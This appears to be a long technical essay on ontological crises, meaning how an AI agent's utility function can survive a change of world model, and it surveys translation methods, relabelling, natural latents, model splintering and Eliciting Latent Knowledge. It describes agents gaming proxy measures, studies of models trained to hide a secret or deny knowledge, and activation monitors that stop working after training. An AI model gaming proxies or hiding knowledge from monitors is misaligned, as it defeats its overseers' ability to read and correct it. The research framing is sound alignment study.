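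This reply is stronger than the diamond case suggests, because Hibbard's descriptions need not mention atoms. Photographs of John Smith will still look like him after physicists discover quarks. Designers could describe diamond by its density, its hardness and the way it bends light. Any accurate model has to predict those measurements, whatever its basic objects are, so the agent can look for whatever produces them. *Natural Latents (2025)* gives conditions that guarantee that some variables of an old theory carry over to a new one.

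A description of what produces a measurement can fit several things. The light that reaches the camera, the surface of the stone and the whole crystal all help to produce a photograph of a diamond. A new model may divide this chain of causes differently, and the procedure then has to select which part of the chain the utility is about.

#### Flexible descriptions and unnoticed errors

Flexibility also makes wrong matches easier. In the earlier example, the binding procedure mistook days without a medical appointment for John Smith's health. Suppose this time that it gets the first match right. The agent's next model describes him in terms of organs and cells, so his health is spread over thousands of variables and no single structure fits the description as well as before. His appointments are still one variable. The procedure might measure the fit like this:

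| Candidate | Fit in the old model | Fit in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| His actual health | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Days without an appointment | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the procedure finds his health in the old model and nothing in the new one. If the designers lower the threshold to 0.82 to make the description more flexible, the procedure finds only the appointments in the new model. At 0.75 it finds both the appointments and his health, and can't choose between them. No threshold selects his health alone in the new model.

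The wrong match at 0.82 is the dangerous result because the procedure returns exactly one candidate and appears to have worked. The agent's predictions remain accurate. If he usually saw a doctor only when he was ill, the new utility function may also differ little from the old one on past data, so the error may not be obvious until the agent starts cancelling his appointments.

Hibbard's reply depends on a procedure like one Soares considered, in which a system infers a better model and then reinterprets its training data to reattach the value labels. Soares called this promising, but thought it needed new ideas before anyone could formalise it, let alone use it.

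Some descriptions also have no correct match in the new model until somebody decides how they apply. Suppose the new model includes genes, and John Smith turns out to carry one that will probably make him ill in 20 years. The designers' photographs and diary can't show whether he counts as healthy today, because the designers were thinking of a man who was either well or ill and hadn't considered this case. A better matching algorithm wouldn't help, since the description doesn't contain the answer.

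#### People as evidence that it can work

Hibbard's comparison with people somewhat supports his reply. A woman who learns that her mother is made of cells doesn't stop caring about her. Pärnpuu describes a more serious case, a devout Christian who loses her faith. Her reasons for helping the poor came from the Bible, but she may decide she still wants to help them and base that goal on a moral theory instead. People do adapt to such changes, and de Blanc suggests studying how they do it.

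People may have an advantage over Hibbard's agent, however, because someone who studies physics usually keeps the everyday picture of people and furniture and uses the physics only when it helps. Hibbard's agent replaces its whole model with the most probable program. That program could contain both levels, but the prior penalizes any level that isn't needed for prediction. If a separate description of persons adds 50 bits without improving the predictions, it makes the program about 10^15 times less probable, even if it saves a great deal of computing time, because the prior depends only on length. Soares suspects that a solution will require a better understanding of multi-level models, because people seldom think about their surroundings in terms of atoms.

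#### Asking simulated people again

Hibbard's later proposal, in which simulated people rate possible futures, gives him a better reply. The agent communicates with these people through speech and pictures, and that channel stays the same when the program behind it changes. If the agent's new model has quarks in place of atoms and the simulated people still talk as real people would, the agent can keep asking them the same questions.

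The method still needs some binding, because the agent has to recognise death, childhood and guardianship in its model. Hibbard counts the dead as rating a future 0 and lets parents or guardians answer for young children. The agent can't treat silence as death, because a person in a coma is also silent. These descriptions are far fewer than a full account of human values would need, but an error in one of them could matter a great deal. If a new model led the agent to classify coma patients as dead, it would stop counting their interests.

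### Whether a frozen model escapes the crisis

An agent that never changes its ontology can't have an ontological crisis. If the diamond maker's designers freeze its model after binding, the model will always contain carbon atoms to count. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that the problem was not yet a practical one because programmers either kept a system's basic structure fixed or controlled and tested the changes themselves. The robot-arm and Minecraft systems described earlier also avoid it, because their builders froze the world model before using it to pursue goals.

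De Blanc objects that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. For example, a hospital agent might have a frozen model with no microbes in it. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients get an infection if the staff don't wash their hands and 2 per cent if they do, and that washing lowers utility by 0.01. The frozen model predicts a 10 per cent infection rate either way, so the agent values washing at 0.89 and not washing at 0.90. In reality, washing is worth 0.97. The agent therefore loses 0.07 in utility on every patient, and evidence about microbes cannot change its plan.

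The split design, which relearns the model only for prediction, would work for hand-washing, because the old model can recognise a fever without knowing its cause. It works less well when the new objects matter before they have visible effects. If the old model doesn't represent radiation, it will score a workshop full of radium as healthy until the workers become ill. The new model may predict the illness, but with a discount factor of 0.9, an illness 20 steps away gets only 12 per cent of its full weight.

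Designers could also let the agent keep learning, but only among models that contain the original objects. The diamond maker could then consider any theory in which carbon atoms are basic. Evidence for nuclear physics would lead the agent to favor the theory of the hidden computer, one of the few permitted theories that fit the evidence. The world that had a probability of 0.001 in the mixture could become its most probable model, and the diamonds within the agent's reach would be simulated objects that didn't count.

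How much an agent loses by freezing its model therefore depends on its task. A robot vacuum cleaner can probably do its job without changing how it models dust. An agent meant to cure John Smith's illness may need to discover objects that were missing from its first model and recognise which of them make up his health.

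## Can a utility function be carried over from an old model to a new one?

An agent that replaces its model doesn't have to discard its old goal. Both models describe the same world, so the agent can try to work out which old states each new state resembles and score the new state accordingly. De Blanc proposed a way to do this in the paper that introduced ontological crises, and tried it on a very small example. Other researchers have suggested different approaches, and some recent experiments measure how well concepts carry over from one neural network to another.

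### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc works with finite models. Each has a list of hidden states, a matrix Tˣ for every action x, and a matrix A for the sensors. For one starting state, a column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state after action x. A column of A gives the probabilities of the possible sensor readings in one state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The translation φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which averages the old utilities using those probabilities:

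(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summing over every old state r

Suppose a state in the new model corresponds to a clean floor in the old model with probability 0.7 and a dirty one with probability 0.3. If the old utility was 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, the new state's utility is 0.7.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other. Take a new state, translate it into old states, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from an old state, and the two models should agree about sensor readings:

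φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The second line follows de Blanc's prose explanation rather than his printed formula, which has an extra factor there that makes the matrix dimensions incompatible. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. He then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

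The method uses only how states behave, so it suits a learned model whose states have no names. It could help the robot vacuum cleaner that swapped a program tracking dust for a shorter one tracking the time since each square was last brushed. If dust builds up steadily, "brushed five hours ago" in the new program behaves like a particular amount of dust in the old one. The translation would match the two, and the robot would again prefer clean squares.

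#### The corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best φ that his program found was:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
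| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so its old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1). The translated utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

A goal in the middle of the corridor carries over less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0), the translation would give (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The agent would go to the second square of the new corridor and value the middle square about half as much.

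Whether that is right depends on why the designers chose the second square. In the old corridor, it was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. No square in the new corridor meets both conditions. If the designers wanted the agent two steps from a door at the right end, they would now want it on the middle square, but the translated utility sends it to the second. No method can recover the designers' reason from the old utilities alone, because that information isn't in them.

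The simulation is also rough away from the ends. In the new model, a step right from the middle square always leads to square 4. If the agent predicts this step by translating into the old model and back, it gets square 4 with probability 0.36, square 5 with probability 0.50 and square 3 with probability 0.14. De Blanc observes that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the two end squares but not of the middle one. The middle square comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

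#### Limits of the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants to start discussion of the subject, not settle it. His program started from random values and made small improvements until it could find no more. Different starts led to different stopping points, called local optima, and the φ above is the best of 10 runs. An agent with a larger model could easily settle on a poor translation without knowing a better one existed.

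He also says the method isn't tractable for large models. A model with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, so for two such models, φ alone would have about 10^12 entries. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths.

Two further problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. First, if two rooms look identical and the agent can only stay or switch rooms, a translation that swaps the rooms fits as well as the correct one. Second, because each column of φ must add up to 1, the translation must treat every new state as a blend of old ones, with a utility between theirs. A workshop full of radium looks and behaves like an ordinary workshop for a long time, so the translation will probably match the two and give the radium no importance of its own.

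For practical use, de Blanc suggests that programmers define the utility function on one model they understand, then have a program translate it to a family of other models before they switch the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, and no later update would change it. But the family has to include whatever model the agent eventually needs.

### Translating concepts between neural networks

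Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried out a calculation of the same form on large language models. They used probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in a model's hidden state that detect some concept. Let w be the weights of a probe for model A. To use it on model B, they fitted a linear map M, plus a constant b, that estimates A's hidden state from B's:

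score of B's state h = w · (M h + b)

The probe corresponds to U, and the map corresponds to φ. The researchers ran both models on the same neutral text and fitted the map to the pairs of hidden states, whereas de Blanc had the models simulate each other. None of the texts used to test the concepts were used to fit the map.

They tested models from three families, with between 8 and 12 billion parameters, on two concepts: whether an answer was true and whether a Yelp review was positive. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if model B's own probe scored 0.90 and a transferred probe kept 85 per cent of that margin over chance, it would score 0.84.

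Sadeghi and Becker also transferred steering directions, which researchers add to a hidden state to push a model towards a concept. These lost more of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the study's preset criteria.

Within each model, the direction that detected a concept best was not the one that steered the model best. Sadeghi and Becker explain that a probe can detect a concept well by exploiting things that merely vary with it. An agent that uses a transferred probe as its utility function may therefore change those things instead of the concept itself, much as the agent in the earlier example cancelled John Smith's medical appointments.

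Other papers report similar results. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated steering directions from a labelled collection of concepts into a second model. The translated directions scored within 5.6 points of that model's own directions on a measure of faithfulness. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted a rotation on one set of concepts, tested it on others, and reported approximate agreement between language and vision models.

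In all these experiments, both networks had already learned the concept from broadly similar human-made data. The experiments show that a translation often exists between two such networks. They don't test a network that has dropped a concept or split it into parts, and none of them had an agent acting to raise the transferred score.

### Attaching the labels again

Soares suggested that an agent could go back to its original labelled examples instead of translating from the old model. The agent keeps the raw recordings from which its designers taught it the goal. When it adopts a new model q′, it works out which of the new hidden states probably produced each recording, then fits a new utility function to the labels. One way to write this is to choose the u′ that minimises

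Σ ( yᵢ − Σ P(z | hᵢ, q′) · u′(z) )²

The outer sum is over the labelled recordings, where hᵢ is a recording, yᵢ is its label, and z is a hidden history that might explain the recording. The formula doesn't use the old model, so an error in the old binding won't necessarily carry over.

The labels usually leave the answer open. With a thousand examples and a million hidden histories to score, the examples leave at least 999,000 of the scores undetermined unless the designers add other assumptions. Soares therefore wants the system to identify which differences its examples don't cover and ask its operators about them. He expects this to be hard to get right. The system might spend two weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and ask whether happy people need brains only after the operators had lost interest.

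The labels also contain the labellers' mistakes. Suppose somebody labelled a photograph of a floor "clean" when there was dust under the rug. The robot's better model may infer the dust, and a utility function fitted to that label will then count a floor with dust under the rug as clean.

#### Frozen and refitted probes

Engineers face a small version of this problem when they use probes to monitor a language model and then train the model further. They can keep the old probe or refit it to the same labelled examples.

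In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning for safety, retrained probes regained most of what the frozen ones had lost. Training aimed at privacy did the most damage to the probes for private information. If this pattern is general, training an agent harder on its goal may make an earlier method of reading that goal from the model stop working.

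Sometimes an engineer can avoid a complete refit. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each input by its similarity to a set of reference examples, which engineers can rerun through the updated model. Ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after the model was trained to refuse harmful requests. One version of the method greatly reduced this loss. Another improved results on the 3-billion-parameter model but worsened them on a 7-billion-parameter model.

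The damage depends on how the model is changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes that kept working on models fine-tuned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reused a dictionary of learned features on a small model after half of the model's weights were deleted. The share of variation in the model's activity that the dictionary failed to account for rose from 1.1 per cent to 2.4 per cent when the weights to delete were chosen carefully, and to 7.7 per cent when they were chosen by a cruder method.

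*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows when refitting stops working. In one experiment, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A rotation recovered about half of the change, and a more flexible linear map recovered all of it. In another case, freshly trained probes failed too because the model no longer stored the information, so relabelling could not connect a goal to it.

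These updates changed one network a little at a time and kept its architecture the same. A new ontology would be a larger change. Again, nobody tested what happens when an agent maximises the refitted score.

#### Relearning the reward

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that learned tasks from demonstrations and reused parts of its world model on new tasks. When the researchers transferred only the network that encodes observations and the one that predicts the effects of actions, and trained the reward from scratch, the robot did about as well as when they transferred everything. This supports relearning the reward, but the old and new tasks had different goals, so the experiment can't show whether the same goal can be carried over to a new model.

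*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, finds a similar gap in work on agents that learn about their world before they receive a reward. Researchers test these agents in environments whose rules stay fixed, but have not tested them when goals and rules both keep changing.

### Keeping part of the model in place

An agent would have less to translate if a revision left the relevant part of its model unchanged. Models with several levels could allow this, and Soares suspects a solution will need them. The agent describes floors and people at an upper level and atoms at a lower one, with links between them, and the designers attach the utility to the upper level. When the agent replaces atoms with quarks, it revises the lower level and the links but keeps its description of floors and people.

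But the links can be wrong in the same way as a binding. If the agent wrongly links "healthy" to a set of cells that stay quiet when nobody visits a doctor, its upper level looks unchanged while its plans go wrong. Discoveries can also change the upper level, as when doctors found that one named illness was really several. Much of what people know may not belong to any single level of detail. Soares offers no algorithm for building such models, and regards any work on learning them from sensory data as possible progress.

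*RoleWorld* (2026) gives a partial example. Its world model separates roles, which are functions that objects can perform, from the objects that perform them. In a new world, the roles and their rules stay fixed while the agent works out which object has which role. Designers could attach a utility to a role, such as "whatever keeps the door shut", and let the agent find the object that has that role in the new world. But *RoleWorld* studies prediction, not utility, and its check that a revised model preserves earlier predictions covers only recorded inputs.

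Researchers can also keep the hidden states and correct only the rules that connect them. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) adds a learned correction to an old model's predictions of the next hidden state, so a utility function defined on those states would still apply. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) trains a world model and a reward predictor together in simulation, under many random variations, so that the robot can later adapt its model without receiving rewards. The hidden states must keep their meaning during adaptation, or the reward predictor's outputs will be wrong, as in the earlier example of the reversed numbers. Neither approach can represent a microbe if the original hidden states could not.

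#### Updating only the affected values

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, works out which parts of a utility function need revision when a causal model changes. The model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Vassend defines the value that x adds once y is given as

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

His central condition is that once a variable's direct effects are given, the value it adds depends on nothing else except possibly its causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for that reaction. If a doctor already knows whether the reaction will happen, the risk factor doesn't change the value of giving the drug.

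Under this condition, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable:

u(everything) = Σ u(X | the direct effects of X)

If researchers discover that orange juice and a medicine interact to cause a side effect, the designers add the side effect to the graph and supply a term for it. They then revise the terms for juice and medicine, because each now has a new direct effect. The other terms stay the same. Twenty true-or-false variables have about a million joint states, but Vassend's method needs at most about 320 values if each variable has at most three direct effects.

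The condition assumes that the graph includes every shared effect of its variables. It identifies the terms to revise, but somebody still has to supply their new values, because the old utility function contains no information about how bad the side effect is. The method also doesn't help when a new model replaces all the variables, because it works by keeping those that remain.

### Concepts that different models should share

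*Natural Latents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, asks when a variable in one model must be a function of the variables in another. A latent is a hidden variable, and two conditions make it a natural latent. Let Λ be a variable in the old model and X₁ and X₂ two groups of observations:

- Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.
- Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. They call this redundancy.

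If a new model gives the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and its hidden variable Λ′ also satisfies mediation, the theorem guarantees that Λ = f(Λ′) for some function f. This is because everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ, must pass through Λ′. An old utility U(Λ) then becomes U(f(Λ′)), which is de Blanc's U∘φ without the probabilities.

Nothing weaker than redundancy gives this guarantee. A new model could use X₁ as its hidden variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for any connection between X₁ and X₂. If X₁ didn't determine Λ, then Λ couldn't be recovered from that model's hidden variable.

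The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. Any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are nearly independent of each other. A later theory that correctly explains how the chunks relate must contain enough information to recover the temperature, whatever its basic objects are.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so *Natural Latents* also gives an error bound. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Given one batch of flips, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about which side came up more often in the other. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about that result, given the coin's bias, to twice that amount, or about 0.12 bits.

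The same bound shows how good a robot's sensors have to be. The earlier dust sensor reads "clean" with probability 0.9 over a clean floor and 0.2 over a dirty one. If the floor is equally likely to be either, one reading leaves about 0.60 bits of uncertainty. With a single reading in each group, the bound is about 1.2 bits, which guarantees nothing because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit. With ten independent readings in each group, the bound falls to about 0.03 bits if the floor doesn't change.

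More readings won't help with a variable that barely affects the sensors. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter noted that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. For example, a person's early illness might show up only in a blood test, which would violate the redundancy condition. A reply on the researchers' behalf acknowledged that the theorem has no general error bound for models that agree only roughly about the observations. An agent usually changes its model because the old one predicted something badly, so it would need to find observations on which the two models still agree.

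The theorem also guarantees that f exists but provides no method for finding it. It covers only variables that satisfy the conditions, and many collections of observations have no natural latent. Still, designers can check before a crisis occurs whether the variable they care about is redundant under the old model. An earlier version of *Natural Latents* gave a less satisfactory guarantee because it allowed the variable to be partly random given the observations. The researchers later proved that whenever such a variable exists, a deterministic one does too.

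#### Whether trained models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks converge towards a common way of representing the world as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity measures to account for how wider and deeper networks can look alike by chance. After the correction, networks still tended to place the same items close together, but there was little evidence that their overall arrangements of items converge.

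In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can remove the evidence, because it adjusts the best score over many layers. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

Local agreement would help an agent recognise things similar to its labelled examples, but would help less with the unfamiliar cases where an ontological crisis does the most harm. Networks trained on photographs and text made by people may agree because they share that material, so their agreement is weak evidence about a model that an agent builds from its own experiments.

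### When one concept becomes several

Stuart Armstrong calls a change of model "model splintering" when one situation in the coarse model corresponds to many in the finer one. *Technical model refinement formalism*, a post on this idea since largely superseded by a later one, defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. Researchers can then compare the old and new models and look for features that used to go together but no longer do.

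Political identities have split in this way. A Croat in the 1980s could be a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist without conflict, but in the 1990s these loyalties began to conflict, and someone who had held all three had to choose between them.

The concept of John Smith's health could splinter too. In the agent's old model, he feels well exactly when he has no disease. The new model includes blood tests, and in it, on 10 per cent of days, he has a disease but feels well. A utility function that rewards feeling well and one that rewards having no disease agree on every old example but conflict on those days.

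Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation as a remedy. *Concept Extrapolation* describes this as the skill of safely extending a concept from a narrow training situation to a more general one. The extreme case is defining human beings in terms of quantum fields. People have this skill to some degree, but an aligned AI would need more of it.

After detecting a split, a cautious agent can score each plan under both meanings and rank plans by their lower score. If a painkiller scores 0.9 for feeling well and 0.2 for curing disease, while an operation scores 0.7 on both, the agent chooses the operation. But a detailed model can split a concept in thousands of ways, and there may be no plan that scores well under all of them. Applying this method only to the important splits requires knowing which ones matter, the same difficulty Soares illustrated with questions about the wind. The formalism can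 describe a split precisely, but it does not determine how to extend the concept across it.

### Defining the goal through people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested avoiding ontology identification by defining everything in terms of human behaviour. The agent might do what a person would do in its place, or choose the plan that a person would rate most highly. It then needs its model to predict the person accurately, but it doesn't need to know what the model's internal variables mean. If those variables change and the predictions stay accurate, the goal stays the same. Hibbard uses the same idea when he has simulated people rate possible futures.

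Christiano also says the main limitation is that such an agent works well only if people can model the world about as well as it can. In the earlier hospital example, the agent's frozen model contained no microbes, so the agent rated hand-washing slightly below doing nothing. A simulated doctor from before the discovery of microbes would give the same rating if the agent only described the plan to him, so the agent's better model would not improve the choice. If the doctor instead sees the predicted results, he can notice that fewer patients fall ill, but he will still miss any harm that leaves no visible sign.

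#### Eliciting latent knowledge

The agent could tell people what its model contains before asking what they want. Christiano and colleagues described the difficulty with this in 2021 and called it Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises it as a choice between two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

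Suppose the robot's model contains dust under the rug, but the camera shows a clean floor. The direct translator reports dust, and the human simulator reports a clean floor. Designers want the direct translator, but they can only train on questions whose answers they know, and on those questions the two reporters usually agree. When people mislabel an example, the human simulator fits the label better. If labellers missed hidden dust in 2 per cent of the examples and labelled the rest correctly, a perfect human simulator would match every label, while a perfect direct translator would match only 98 per cent.

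*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers built models with hidden knowledge. Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained a cue such as the name "Bob". Probes in the middle layers often recovered the correct answer anyway. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word, while denying that they knew it. The researchers knew the answers in advance, so these experiments don't test whether a method can recover something that no person knows.

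*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to overcome this limit by training a model under evaluators of varying quality, with a signal indicating how good each one is. At deployment, the designers ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model then has to extrapolate beyond the evaluators it was trained under, and if they all missed the same thing, it may miss it too.

A reporter also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Sadeghi and Becker pushed their three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. This increased the share of abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on those they gave consistently. The method rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model had produced the right answer in another attempt.

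### Going back to observations

If every translation seems too unreliable, designers can instead define the utility function over observations, which don't change with the agent's theory of physics. De Blanc notes that people and other animals rely partly on this kind of reinforcement.

Defining utility over observations brings back the motive for self-delusion that Hibbard set out to remove. It is safer to use observations as evidence about what the goal refers to. Soares's proposal uses labelled recordings this way, and its agent still tries to change the hidden state of the floor rather than the reading. Faking a new reading gains the agent nothing as long as the designers protect the old recordings and don't let the agent add to them.

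Observations aren't entirely stable either. If engineers replace the robot's two-valued dust sensor with a camera, a utility function defined on the readings "clean" and "dirty" doesn't assign a value to photographs. The engineers would have to decide which photographs count as "clean", and the robot would need a new binding even though its theory of dust hadn't changed.
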